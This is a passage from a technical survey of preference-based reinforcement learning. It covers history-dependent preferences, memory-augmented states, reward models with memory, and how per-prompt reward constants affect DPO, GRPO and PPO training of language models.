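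This has nearly the same form as the result for PbOP, whose average regret falls below $\epsilon$ after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The main advantage of the likelihood method is that it also covers many problems in which the robot cannot observe the full state, such as some where it sees only part of a room.

### Few samples can still need too much computation

All these guarantees bound the number of episodes or comparisons, but not the computation between episodes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient because the feedback is non-Markovian. Wang and colleagues add that it is inefficient in general, even with a small table of states.

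Step 4 shows why the algorithm is slow. To check whether a single policy survives, the learner must find the opponent that does best against it. This requires a backup over histories, and the earlier example has $2.6\times10^{15}$ histories at its last step. The learner must then search the surviving policies for the most informative pair. It repeats the checks and the search in every round.

A cleverer search might avoid listing the histories, but it probably can't be fast for every utility. Consider an environment with one state, $H$ steps and two actions called "true" and "false". The judge's utility is 1 if the $H$ choices, read as the values of $H$ variables, satisfy a given logical formula, and 0 otherwise. The formula can be satisfied exactly when the highest achievable utility is 1, so finding an optimal policy solves the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm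 solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Yet this problem requires almost no data. The transitions are known, and the utility has a single known feature, whether the formula is satisfied, so the guarantee of Pacchiano and colleagues for known transitions applies with $d=1$. But their algorithm learns from a comparison only if the two trajectories differ in this feature, so it must first find a solution to the formula.

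The best policy in this example doesn't need memory, since it is a fixed list of $H$ actions. The difficulty is that the utility cannot be divided among the steps. With an additive utility, the backup can evaluate choices one step at a time, and Wu and Sun's randomised value iteration runs in polynomial time using the same kind of comparisons. The matching example is an intermediate case, because adding one remembered bit to the state would make ordinary backups correct.

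Preferences that depend only on the final state are also tractable, even when they are cyclic. Wang and colleagues run two learners against each other, each in its own copy of the environment. After each pair of episodes, the first learner receives the judge's answer, 1 or 0, as its end-of-episode reward, and the second receives the opposite. Each learner's reward changes from round to round because its opponent keeps improving, so each needs an algorithm for adversarial Markov decision processes, which keeps regret low even if an adversary picks the rewards. When both have low regret, their average play approaches the equilibrium of the game.

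Such algorithms run efficiently on tables of states and use at most on the order of $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes and comparisons. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 40 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

With linear function approximation instead of a table, the calculations remain efficient, but the bound becomes $d^7H^{14}/\epsilon^7$. For ten features, ten steps and the same accuracy, that is $10^{28}$ episodes, far too many to run. The exponents come from the algorithm the paper uses to handle changing rewards. The construction accepts any algorithm of this type, so a better one would lower the bound.

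## Adding memory to the state

A Bellman backup over histories is correct for any utility, but there are too many histories to compute with. Most of what a history contains doesn't matter to the judge, though. The learner can often replace it with a short summary $z_h$ and treat the pair $(s_h,z_h)$ as the state. Ordinary backups are correct on these enlarged states under two conditions:

1. The learner can update the summary from its old value and the latest step, $z_{h+1}=f(z_h,s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})$.
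2. The quantity to maximise is a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on that step's state, summary and action, and perhaps on the next state and summary.

The goal is then an additive reward on the enlarged states, so everything said earlier about additive rewards applies, including potential shaping. The potentials can now depend on the summary.

### One remembered bit

In the matching example, the judge wants action $a$ at $m$ after $L$ and action $b$ after $R$. Let $z$ be 1 if the robot came through $L$ and 0 if it came through $R$. The state $m$ splits into $(m,1)$ and $(m,0)$. The last step pays 1 for $a$ in the first of these and for $b$ in the second, and otherwise nothing, so

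$$V(m,1)=\max(1,0)=1,\qquad V(m,0)=\max(0,1)=1.$$

The opening action that leads to $L$ with probability 0.9 has a value of $0.9\times1+0.1\times1=1$. Without the bit, the learner could settle on a policy that scores 0.9.

The bit is enough no matter how many steps the robot takes to get from $L$ or $R$ to $m$. Ten steps in between would produce a very large number of histories, but adding the bit would only double the size of the table of values.

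The number of comparisons can rise faster than the size of the table, since the Preference-to-Reward interface's bound for single-step comparisons quadruples. The person would also need to know how the robot reached $m$, because whether action $a$ is good there depends on the path. Comparisons of whole trajectories already include that information.

### The running total

In the win-probability example, rewards are additive, but the robot wants to beat an opponent who always gets 2.5. The summary here is the total collected so far, $g$, which is 0 or 2 when the robot reaches $m$. Let $W(G)$ be the chance that a final return of $G$ beats the opponent. A judge who makes no mistakes gives $W=1$ above 2.5, one half at 2.5 and 0 below. The learner treats $W(G)$ as the only reward and collects it at the end. The action "safe" adds 1, and "risky" adds 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts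 1, so

$$V(m,0)=\max\big[W(1),\ 0.4\,W(3)+0.6\,W(-1)\big]=\max[0,\ 0.4]=0.4,$$

$$V(m,2)=\max\big[W(3),\ 0.4\,W(5)+0.6\,W(1)\big]=\max[1,\ 0.4]=1.$$

The robot should play risky after 0 and safe after 2. The opening that leads to $m$ has value $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1=0.7$, compared with 0.5 for taking the certain 2.5.

The same backup can check whether a policy is a von Neumann winner. Make the policy just found the new opponent. It ends on −1 with probability 0.3 and on 3 with probability 0.7, so $W$ is now 0.15 at −1, 0.3 at 1 and at 2.5, 0.65 at 3, and 1 at 5. Then

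$$V(m,0)=\max[0.3,\ 0.35]=0.35,\qquad V(m,2)=\max[0.65,\ 0.58]=0.65,$$

and the opening that leads to $m$ is worth exactly 0.5, while the certain 2.5 is worth 0.3. No policy can do better than break even, however much it remembers. The earlier table showed this by listing every deterministic policy, which would be impossible in a longer problem.

The robot can't observe $g$ because the rewards are hidden, so it has to add up fitted rewards, which may differ from the true ones by shaping. With a single starting state, the state and the total together still distinguish the same histories, because shaping changes the total on arrival at $m$ by the same amount whatever the route. The opponent's return has to come from the same fitted reward so that the unknown constant cancels.

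A running total can also take too many values. If rewards are arbitrary decimals, almost every history may have a different total. Rounding reduces the number of totals but introduces some error. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, rounding each reward to the nearest 0.01 leaves at most 1,001 totals, each off by at most 0.05. The logistic function has a slope of at most 0.25, so this error changes a win probability by at most about 0.0125. If the judge always picks the higher return, however, even a small error can turn a narrow loss into a win.

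### Judging only the final state

These backups need a fixed opponent. When preferences are cyclic, a policy that beats one opponent may lose to another. For preferences that depend only on the final state, Wang and colleagues run two learners against each other. Each learner's regret is its shortfall against the best single Markov policy in hindsight.

Suppose neither learner's regret exceeds $R$ after $K$ rounds. Let $\bar\pi_1$ be the policy that picks one of the rounds at random and plays the first learner's policy from that round for a whole episode, and define $\bar\pi_2$ in the same way. Adding the two regret bounds, and ignoring random variation, gives

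$$\Pr(\pi\succ\bar\pi_2)-\Pr(\bar\pi_1\succ\pi')\le\frac{2R}{K}$$

for all Markov policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and for mixtures of them. Setting $\pi=\bar\pi_2$ makes the first term one half, so $\bar\pi_1$ wins with probability at least $\tfrac12-2R/K$ against any opponent. If both regrets are 500 after 100,000 rounds, no policy beats $\bar\pi_1$ with probability above 0.51.

If regret grows no faster than $\beta K^{1-c}$, the theorem needs $K=(4\beta/\epsilon)^{1/c}$ rounds. Halving the permitted error $\epsilon$ therefore takes four times as many rounds for tables of states, where $c=1/2$, and 128 times as many for the linear method, where $c=1/7$. The seventh power in the bound given earlier comes from the linear method's exponent, $1/c=7$.

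Regret against Markov policies is enough because the judge looks only at the final state. If the judge also looked at the route, an opponent with memory might beat $\bar\pi_1$ even though no Markov policy could. The method extends to such judges if the states also record the relevant part of the route, so that the final state includes it. In the earlier cyclic example, where the robot chooses $x$ or $y$ twice, the judge cares about both actions. If the final state records both, preferences again depend only on the final state. A Markov policy on the enlarged states can then play the winning mixture, since its rule at $m$ can depend on the first action.

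Wang and colleagues leave open whether the search for a von Neumann winner can be turned into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner.

### Preferences that no reward can express

So far, a reward has described the goal, even if only on enlarged states or against a given opponent. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) starts from preferences instead. Its Direct Preference Process has finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed horizon, and an environment in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. The goal is a preference relation between lotteries over trajectories. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a lottery preferred to its own.

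Such preferences can be written as expected total reward exactly when they have four properties, by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- The judge can rank any two lotteries.
- The ranking is transitive.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes how they rank or makes them tie (convexity).
- If $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$ (interpolation).

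The reward in this theorem may depend on the entire history. The theorem therefore covers the matching judge, because the whole utility can be given as a reward on the last step. It does not guarantee that a short summary of the history exists.

Bellman's method also works under weaker assumptions. Colaço Carr and colleagues drop interpolation and replace convexity with consistency, under which mixing the same third lottery into two others may create a tie but never reverses their ranking. They prove that a deterministic optimal policy still exists. The learner can find it by working backwards, choosing after each history the action whose lottery the judge likes best, given the choices already made for later steps. The usual Bellman equation is the special case in which the judge ranks lotteries by expected reward.

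In one of their examples, a judge ranks deliveries by the expected number of intact parcels and uses time only to break ties. Lottery $A$ delivers one parcel in 10 minutes, $B$ delivers one in 4 minutes, and $C$ delivers two in 10 minutes. The judge prefers $C$ to $B$ and $B$ to $A$. A mixture of $A$ and $C$ that gives $C$ even a 0.001 chance delivers more than one parcel on average, so it beats $B$. Without $C$, the mixture is $A$, which loses to $B$. No mixture ties with $B$, so no reward function can express this ranking.

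The backup still works if each history has a pair of values, one for parcels and one for negative minutes. The learner averages each value over what may happen next, picks the action with the highest first value and uses the second value to break ties. Among actions worth (1, −10), (1, −4) and (0.9, −1), it picks the one worth (1, −4). However, exact ties are rare when values are estimated from data, and an error of 0.001 in the number of parcels would override any difference in time. The result shows that an optimal policy exists, but not that a learner can find one.

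Another of their judges ranks every plan with some chance of disaster below every plan with none, and ranks the risky plans by that chance alone. Two harmless plans of different quality therefore tie once each is mixed with the same disaster in the same proportion, which violates convexity but not consistency.

A ranking of all lotteries must also be consistent, as Colaço Carr and colleagues show with a small artificial case. Maximising the average return over the worst half of episodes also lacks consistency. In the earlier robot example, the best plan at the start includes gambling after earning 0. But once the robot has earned 0, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages 0, while the certain option gives 1. The certain option now ranks higher, so no policy is best both at the start and after earning 0.

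Cyclic preferences are not transitive, so the theorem does not cover them either.

### How much a policy has to remember

Colaço Carr and colleagues also show that, for total, transitive and consistent preferences, a policy that sees only a summary of the history can be optimal exactly when, for every value of the summary, all possible histories of a given length that share that value have at least one optimal action in common. In the matching example, the state $m$ alone does not meet this condition, because $a$ is the only optimal action after $L$ and $b$ is the only one after $R$. Adding the bit distinguishes the two cases.

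The test concerns only actions, so a policy may need less memory than the backups used to find it. In the earlier example of the track that damages the robot's cargo, the best delivery in the town is the same by either route, but is worth 2 by road and 1 by track. Suppose that taking the track also gives an immediate reward of 0.5. The road is still better, since it is worth 2 and the track is worth $0.5+1=1.5$. But a value-based learner with a single value $v$ for the town compares $v$ with $0.5+v$ and takes the track, whatever $v$ is. It needs to remember the route to value the town correctly, although the resulting policy will never use that memory.

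Since the exact test is hard to apply, Colaço Carr and colleagues add a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Its two parts resemble the two conditions at the start of this section. First, the current summary and action must determine the probabilities of the next observation, and together with that observation they must determine the next summary. The researchers call this a strong assumption. Second, the preferences must depend only on how often each pair of summary and action occurs, with occurrences weighted by time if necessary.

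### Reward models with memory

In all these examples, somebody knew which summary to use, but a model can also learn one. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) does this with an LSTM, a neural network that carries a vector of numbers forward and updates it at each step. The model predicts a reward from the current state, the action and this vector, then adds up the rewards to predict the trajectory's total score. It was trained on one score per trajectory, calculated from a known reward function, so the experiments involved neither people nor comparisons.

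Four of the five tasks take place on a square where the state contains only the robot's position:

- In Timer, a treasure zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards.
- In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- In Key, the treasure pays only if the robot has already visited another zone to collect a key.
- In Charger, the treasure pays more the longer the robot has spent in a charging zone.

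The fifth task is a lunar lander that has to spend 50 steps on its pad and then take off and hover.

On the Key task, a model without memory predicted trajectory scores with a mean squared error of 7.76. The best LSTM design overall, which passes the latest state and action directly to the part that predicts rewards, reduced this to 0.39. Its memory vector had only two components. When Early and colleagues plotted the vector's values, they formed separate groups depending on whether the agent had the key, which showed that the network had learned to track the one piece of history that mattered for the reward.

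*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) fits a model with memory to human comparisons. A transformer is a network that processes a whole sequence and learns how much weight to give each part. In this model, the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the segment up to step $t$, while the weight $w_t$ on each step depends on the complete segment. The probability of preferring a segment follows the Bradley-Terry model with $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$ as the utility. The researchers themselves compared pairs of three-second clips, each 100 steps long, and gave between 100 and 1,000 answers per dataset. They then trained policies with IQL, a value-based offline method.

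| Tasks (four datasets each) | True task reward | Reward model without memory | LSTM reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The robot arm numbers are success rates in percent. The others are scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. All are averages over eight runs.

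The table is weak evidence that people's judgements depend on history. The LSTM model also has memory, but it did only slightly better than the memoryless model in the maze and worse with the robot arm. Kim and colleagues also repeated the tests with a simulated judge whose utility was additive, so its preferences did not depend on history. In the maze, the transformer still scored 50.0 and the memoryless model 26.3. They suggest that the transformer's rewards are better shaped for learning. On the hopping and walking tasks, most of the 21-point gap comes from a single dataset, where the memoryless model's scores had a standard deviation of 30 across runs.

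In a separate, more convincing demonstration, Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to teach the hopping robot to do two backflips in one jump. The robot failed to learn this from a memoryless reward. A single moment of the jump does not show how many turns the robot has completed.

### When the reward model remembers more than the policy

Giving the reward model memory does not automatically give the policy memory. In the system of Early and colleagues, the policy shares the reward model's memory by receiving the LSTM's vector along with the state at every step. If the vector contains everything the fitted reward depends on, backups are correct for that reward. Agents trained on the true rewards but shown only the ordinary state did poorly. Agents given the learned vector came closest to the performance of agents that saw the true hidden information, and outperformed them on Timer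 and the lunar lander.

In the main experiments of Kim and colleagues, the reward depends on up to 100 past steps, while the policy and the value estimates depend only on the current state. As in the matching example, a state then has no single correct value. The policies still scored well, which suggests that this mismatch did little harm on these tasks, perhaps because a robot's current position and speed contain most of the relevant information about its recent past.

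Kim and colleagues also gave the policy and value estimates some history by adding the previous step's predicted reward to the state. The transformer's average fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the maze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on the hopping and walking tasks. They attribute the drop to IQL's settings, which its designers had tuned for ordinary states. Whatever the cause, the experiment is a weak test of matched memory, because one predicted reward is a poor substitute for 100 steps of history. An LSTM's vector satisfies the first condition at the start of this section by design. A transformer with a sliding window has no such vector, and the only summary sure to match its memory is the window itself.

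The weights create a second mismatch, because Kim and colleagues fit the weighted sum to people's choices but train the policy to maximise the unweighted rewards. Suppose one segment has rewards of 0.8 and 0.8 with weights of 0.5 each, and another has rewards of 1.0 and 0.7 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The weighted sums are 0.80 and 0.76, so the model predicts that people prefer the first segment. The unweighted sums are 1.6 and 1.7, so the second segment scores higher. Giving the policy more memory would not fix this, because it would still maximise the unweighted rewards.

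A reward model with memory can be harmful even when the judge's utility is additive. Suppose the judge gives 1 for action $a$ at $m$ and 0 for $b$, regardless of the route to $m$. Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot rule out a fitted reward that adds 2 for arriving from $L$ and subtracts 2 on the next step. This is potential shaping with a history-dependent potential.

| Route | Fitted reward for $a$ at $m$ | Fitted reward for $b$ at $m$ |
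|---|---|---|
| Through $L$ | −1 | −2 |
| Through $R$ | 1 | 0 |

Action $a$ is better by 1 on both routes. But suppose that 90% of the recorded uses of $a$ came after $L$ and 90% of the recorded uses of $b$ came after $R$. An offline learner that ignores the route then estimates

$$a:\ 0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times1=-0.8,\qquad b:\ 0.1\times(-2)+0.9\times0=-0.2,$$

and wrongly chooses $b$. A memoryless reward model would have found the right action. It is therefore safer to give the reward model memory only when it predicts new comparisons better with memory than without, and then to give the policy the same memory.

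### Finding the summary from comparisons

Colaço Carr and colleagues leave the question of how hard it is to learn a good summary for future work. Early and colleagues trained on exact scores and knew in advance that two numbers would be enough. A learner that trains on comparisons lacks both advantages. When they swapped some of the trajectories' scores to simulate mistakes, the best model usually outperformed the memoryless one until at least 30% of the labels were wrong. They did not test that model on pairwise choices, which would require a different training objective.

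Comparisons can show fairly quickly that something is missing from the state. In the matching example, the best additive fit predicts 50% for every pair, and a few dozen answers would usually show that this is wrong. Identifying what is missing requires a list of candidates. If the summary is one bit that records whether the robot was in a certain state at a certain earlier step, ten states and nine earlier steps give 90 candidates. The number of comparisons needed to choose among candidates typically grows with the logarithm of their number, so 90 is manageable. If the bit could be any yes-or-no function of the history, the logarithm of the number of candidates would be about as large as the number of histories.

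The trajectories also have to differ in whatever part of the history affects the judge's preferences. If the robot always goes through $L$, no number of comparisons can distinguish a judge who likes $a$ from one who likes $a$ only after $L$. The learner would have to try the other route before it had any evidence that the route mattered.

Even a summary that predicts every comparison may describe the judge's psychology instead of the judge's goals. Early and colleagues mention the peak-end rule, the tendency to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. A model of such a judge would need to track the peak so far. A holiday planner that maximised the fitted reward would arrange one spectacular day and a pleasant last evening, at the expense of the rest of the trip. Early and colleagues leave open whether the planner should do this. The comparisons can't settle the question,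 because they would be the same if the judge really did care most about the peak and the ending.

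## Language models

When developers train a language model on preferences, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model fitted to these choices gives a score $r(x,y)$ to answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the language model then trains on the scores. These comparisons leave a separate unknown additive constant in the scores for each prompt. The language model mostly does not need extra memory, because the text already records what has happened.

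### One constant for each prompt

A prompt is a starting state, and people rarely compare answers to different prompts. As with the robot's depot and warehouse, the learner can add any function $c(x)$ of the prompt to the reward without changing comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Whether this matters depends on how the learner uses the rewards.

The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the best policy for this objective in closed form:

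$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the policy stays the same. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with scores of 1 and 3, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and $\beta=1$. The numerators are 2.17 and 4.02, so the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Raising the scores to 101 and 103 multiplies both numerators by $e^{100}$ and leaves these probabilities unchanged.

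Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that the paper introduces, uses this cancellation to avoid fitting a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry probability for two answers to that prompt. The probability then contains only the policy and the reference model, so the learner can fit the policy directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. In the example, the log ratios are −0.82 and 1.18, which differ by 2, as the scores do. DPO in effect fixes a zero point for the prompt, because the log ratios must come from probabilities that sum to one.

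Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt. It samples several answers to the prompt, scores them, and subtracts the group's average from each score. Scores of 1, 3, 2 and 2 become −1, 1, 0 and 0, and so do scores of 101, 103, 102 and 102. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which adding a constant doesn't change. Training makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

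The average includes the answer being judged, which shrinks every centred score slightly. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) notes that with $G$ answers, multiplying by $G/(G-1)$ corrects this. The answer with a score of 3 then has a centred score of $1\times\tfrac43$, which equals its lead over the average of the other three, $3-\tfrac53$. A weighted average can give less noise than the plain average because, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out, longer answers produce larger gradients and often have different rewards. A constant added to every score raises the weighted average by the same amount, so it cancels there too.

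### What a critic has to fit

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work on language models, uses a critic instead of the group average. The critic is a second network that estimates the value $V$ of the text so far. The learner then needs only one answer per prompt, which it evaluates by subtracting the critic's estimate from the answer's score. If the reward contains an extra term $c(x)$, the critic's estimate must include it too.

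*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that PPO can make different updates for two reward functions that differ only by such constants, if the critic starts from the same estimates in both cases. The difference would disappear if the critic had already fitted the constants perfectly. So the constants do not change which policy is optimal, but they make values harder for the critic to learn.

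Reward constants that vary across prompts can make learning with a critic much harder. Suppose that scores for answers to one prompt have a variance of 1, while the constants have a variance of 25 across prompts. A critic that accounts for 90% of the variation in the constants still leaves an error with a variance of 2.5, which is larger than the variance between answers that the learner needs to detect. The average score of 16 other answers to the same prompt has an error variance of only about 0.06, however large the constants are.

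An error that depends only on the prompt adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it, if the learner uses the complete score of each answer. Many versions of PPO also bootstrap, partly replacing the final score with the critic's estimate at a slightly later point in the answer. The error can then bias the update until the critic has fitted it. Suppose an unfinished answer would score 3 if it stopped now and 3.5 on average if it continued, and the reward model adds a constant of 4 for this prompt, which the critic has not yet fitted. With full bootstrapping, stopping counts as $3+4=7$ because it brings the final score immediately, but continuing still counts as 3.5. The learner therefore favours stopping, although continuing would score higher on average. A constant of −4 would push it towards continuing.

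*Direct Preference Optimization* describes the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ as a baseline for each prompt. Leaving it out can make the updates very noisy, and a learned value function used in its place can be difficult to train.

Wu and colleagues avoid the critic by sampling two answers and using only the difference between their scores. Before they add safeguards against large updates, the gradient is the average of

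$$\tfrac12\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}.$$

In their tests on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred this method's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. The two methods differ in more than how they handle constant reward shifts, so we can't attribute the whole margin to the cancellation.

### Critics against group averages

A group average gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same credit. A good critic can show where an answer improved or went wrong, but it takes up memory. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes that PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model.

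*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same objective and the same batch size (the number of trajectories sampled per update). The mathematics runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems. The terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by running commands on a computer, in up to 64 turns.

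| Task | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points (4 and 16 answers) | GRPO level with or ahead of every PPO version (1,024 and 4,096) |
| Terminal tasks | Both PPO versions ahead, by up to 5.9 points (128 and 512 attempts) | All within 0.6 points (2,048) |

Their explanation compares two properties of each method's update. One is the alignment $c$, which measures how closely the average update points in the true direction of improvement. The other is the noise scale $\nu$. For a batch of size $B$, the expected closeness to the true direction is about

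$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but doesn't correct an average update that points in the wrong direction. In a hypothetical example, a critic-based method has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while a critic-free method has an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 2,000. The critic-based method leads by 0.33 to 0.21 with 100 trajectories but trails by 0.78 to 0.87 with 10,000. In the mathematics runs, GRPO overtook only the PPO version that bootstrapped most heavily, as this account predicts.

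How useful the critic is therefore depends on the budget. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342). At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so they are less certain than the mathematics results, which average three runs.

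The scores in these runs came from automatic checks of the answer or the finished task, not from human comparisons, and their zero point was known. The critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer. The runs show that value estimates can help a language model learn, but a critic trained on scores from a preference-trained reward model would also have to fit the constants, and its lead at small batches might be smaller.

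Other papers disagree about how much critics learn within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO critics distinguish between answers but fail to track how the value changes within one answer. Such a critic provides little of the token-by-token credit that makes it worth training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that value-based methods needed fewer samples than value-free ones, and that critics that generate text eventually outperformed the usual kind. The fault may therefore lie in how people build critics rather than in estimating values itself.

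### Scores from different prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the 30% of answers with the highest scores across all prompts. Here, a constant added to all of one prompt's scores doesn't cancel. If answers to one prompt score 3 and 5 and answers to another score 1 and 2, the best two both belong to the first prompt. Adding 10 to the second prompt's scores would make its answers the best two, without changing any comparison within a prompt.

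*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested the effect of removing the constants. It scored 1,512 answers to 378 prompts with six reward models and kept the top 30%. It then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other answers to the same prompt, and selected again. On human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, the answers selected before the subtraction averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. After the subtraction, the average fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points.

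This result is surprising because three of the models learned from pairwise preferences, which do not constrain the constants. Those three still lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, generally more than the models trained on ratings. This is probably because one network scores every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt also affects its scores for others. Its constants can therefore be informative even though the comparisons did not determine them.

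Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some small reward models to match each prompt's average rating and left the average out of the training objective for others. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained to match the average selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than those the other models selected, but ranked answers to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% of pairs against 76.1%). A developer who checks only accuracy within prompts could therefore choose the worse model for filtering data.

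A value estimator has the same difficulty when it covers many prompts. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) trained one on 410 prompts whose reward scales differed, and first normalised the rewards separately for each prompt. This makes the estimator's task easier but discards any real difference in reward between prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a related limit of GRPO. GRPO centres the scores for each prompt separately and never compares scores across prompts, so it can't ensure that the model treats two prompts alike when they differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer.

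### A fixed penalty for cut-off answers

Group centring removes a constant only if every score in the group includes it. Suppose a designer replaces the score of any answer cut off at a length limit with −1. If the complete answers to a prompt score 3 and 5, the cut-off answer has the lowest score. But the reward model could have learned a constant 10 lower for this prompt, so that the complete answers score −7 and −5. The cut-off answer then has the highest score, even after centring, because its score of −1 did not shift with the others.

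Replacing a cut-off answer's score with a fixed value can cause problems because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Subtracting a fixed amount from the answer's own score avoids this, since any constant added to the scores then shifts them all equally. Placing the cut-off answer a fixed distance below the lowest-scoring complete answer in its group also works. Clipping scores to a fixed range can cause the same problem as a replacement score, because the range also depends on the arbitrary zero.

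### Why the text already contains the history

A language model writes one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. An action is the choice of the next token, and adding that token to the text gives the new state. The transitions are deterministic, and the learner knows them in advance.

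When the state is the full history of the text, every history-dependent policy is a Markov policy. The judge's utility can depend on the whole answer in any way, and the learner can still treat it as an additive reward that arrives with the last token. The second reason that Chen and colleagues gave in 2022 therefore does not apply to a single answer written with the full text in view. A table still cannot hold all the states, since 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about $10^{470}$ answers. The learner instead relies on a network to generalise between similar texts.

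The same structure connects DPO to value-based learning. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log ratio for each token in the best policy is a shaped reward:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable value with the penalty included. As with any potential shaping, the $V^*$ terms cancel over a whole answer, except for the value of the prompt. That value is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when people compare them. The policy's probabilities therefore contain the relative action values, and DPO fits them without Bellman backups.

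A known result about deterministic environments also applies to a single prompt. If the judge has a utility, the best single answer wins at least half of its comparisons with any other. When preferences are cyclic, a language model can still play a winning mixture of answers, because the tokens already written show which answer it is following. A fitted reward is less reliable in that case. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the data contain. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. If A is rare in the data and the other two are equally common, the fitted order from best to worst is B, A, C. If C is rare instead, the order is A, C, B.

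### When the context leaves something out

The argument fails if the model's input no longer contains the whole text. Agents that use tools can produce more text than fits in that input, so the software around them may drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Two different histories can then give the model the same input, even though the judge, who sees the full record, prefers a different action for each.

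Suppose a user asks for a dessert, and in 10% of conversations the missing text mentioned a nut allergy. A walnut cake has a utility of 3 for most users and −20 for those with the allergy, while fruit always has a utility of 2. The cake's average utility is $0.9\times3-0.1\times20=0.7$, so the best policy for the shortened text always suggests fruit and scores 2. A model with the full text could suggest fruit only to users with the allergy and would score $0.9\times3+0.1\times2=2.9$.

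A summary that keeps the allergy solves the problem, much as the remembered bit did for the robot. But if the model writes the summary itself, keeping the allergy is an action that may improve the reward only many turns later. A bootstrapping critic given only the shortened text can misestimate that action's value, because the text no longer determines what will follow. A group average over complete episodes avoids this error, though the policy trained with it still lacks the lost information.

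Training an agent for win rate also creates a need for memory when tools or users respond unpredictably. Like the robot facing an opponent certain to score 2.5, the agent may need to take more risks when it is behind than when it is ahead, but a shortened context may no longer include how the earlier steps went.

### Conversations with several turns

In most multi-turn data, people compare only the final answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the alternative, in which people choose at every turn and the conversation continues from the preferred answer. Developers then commonly split the conversation into one training prompt per turn.

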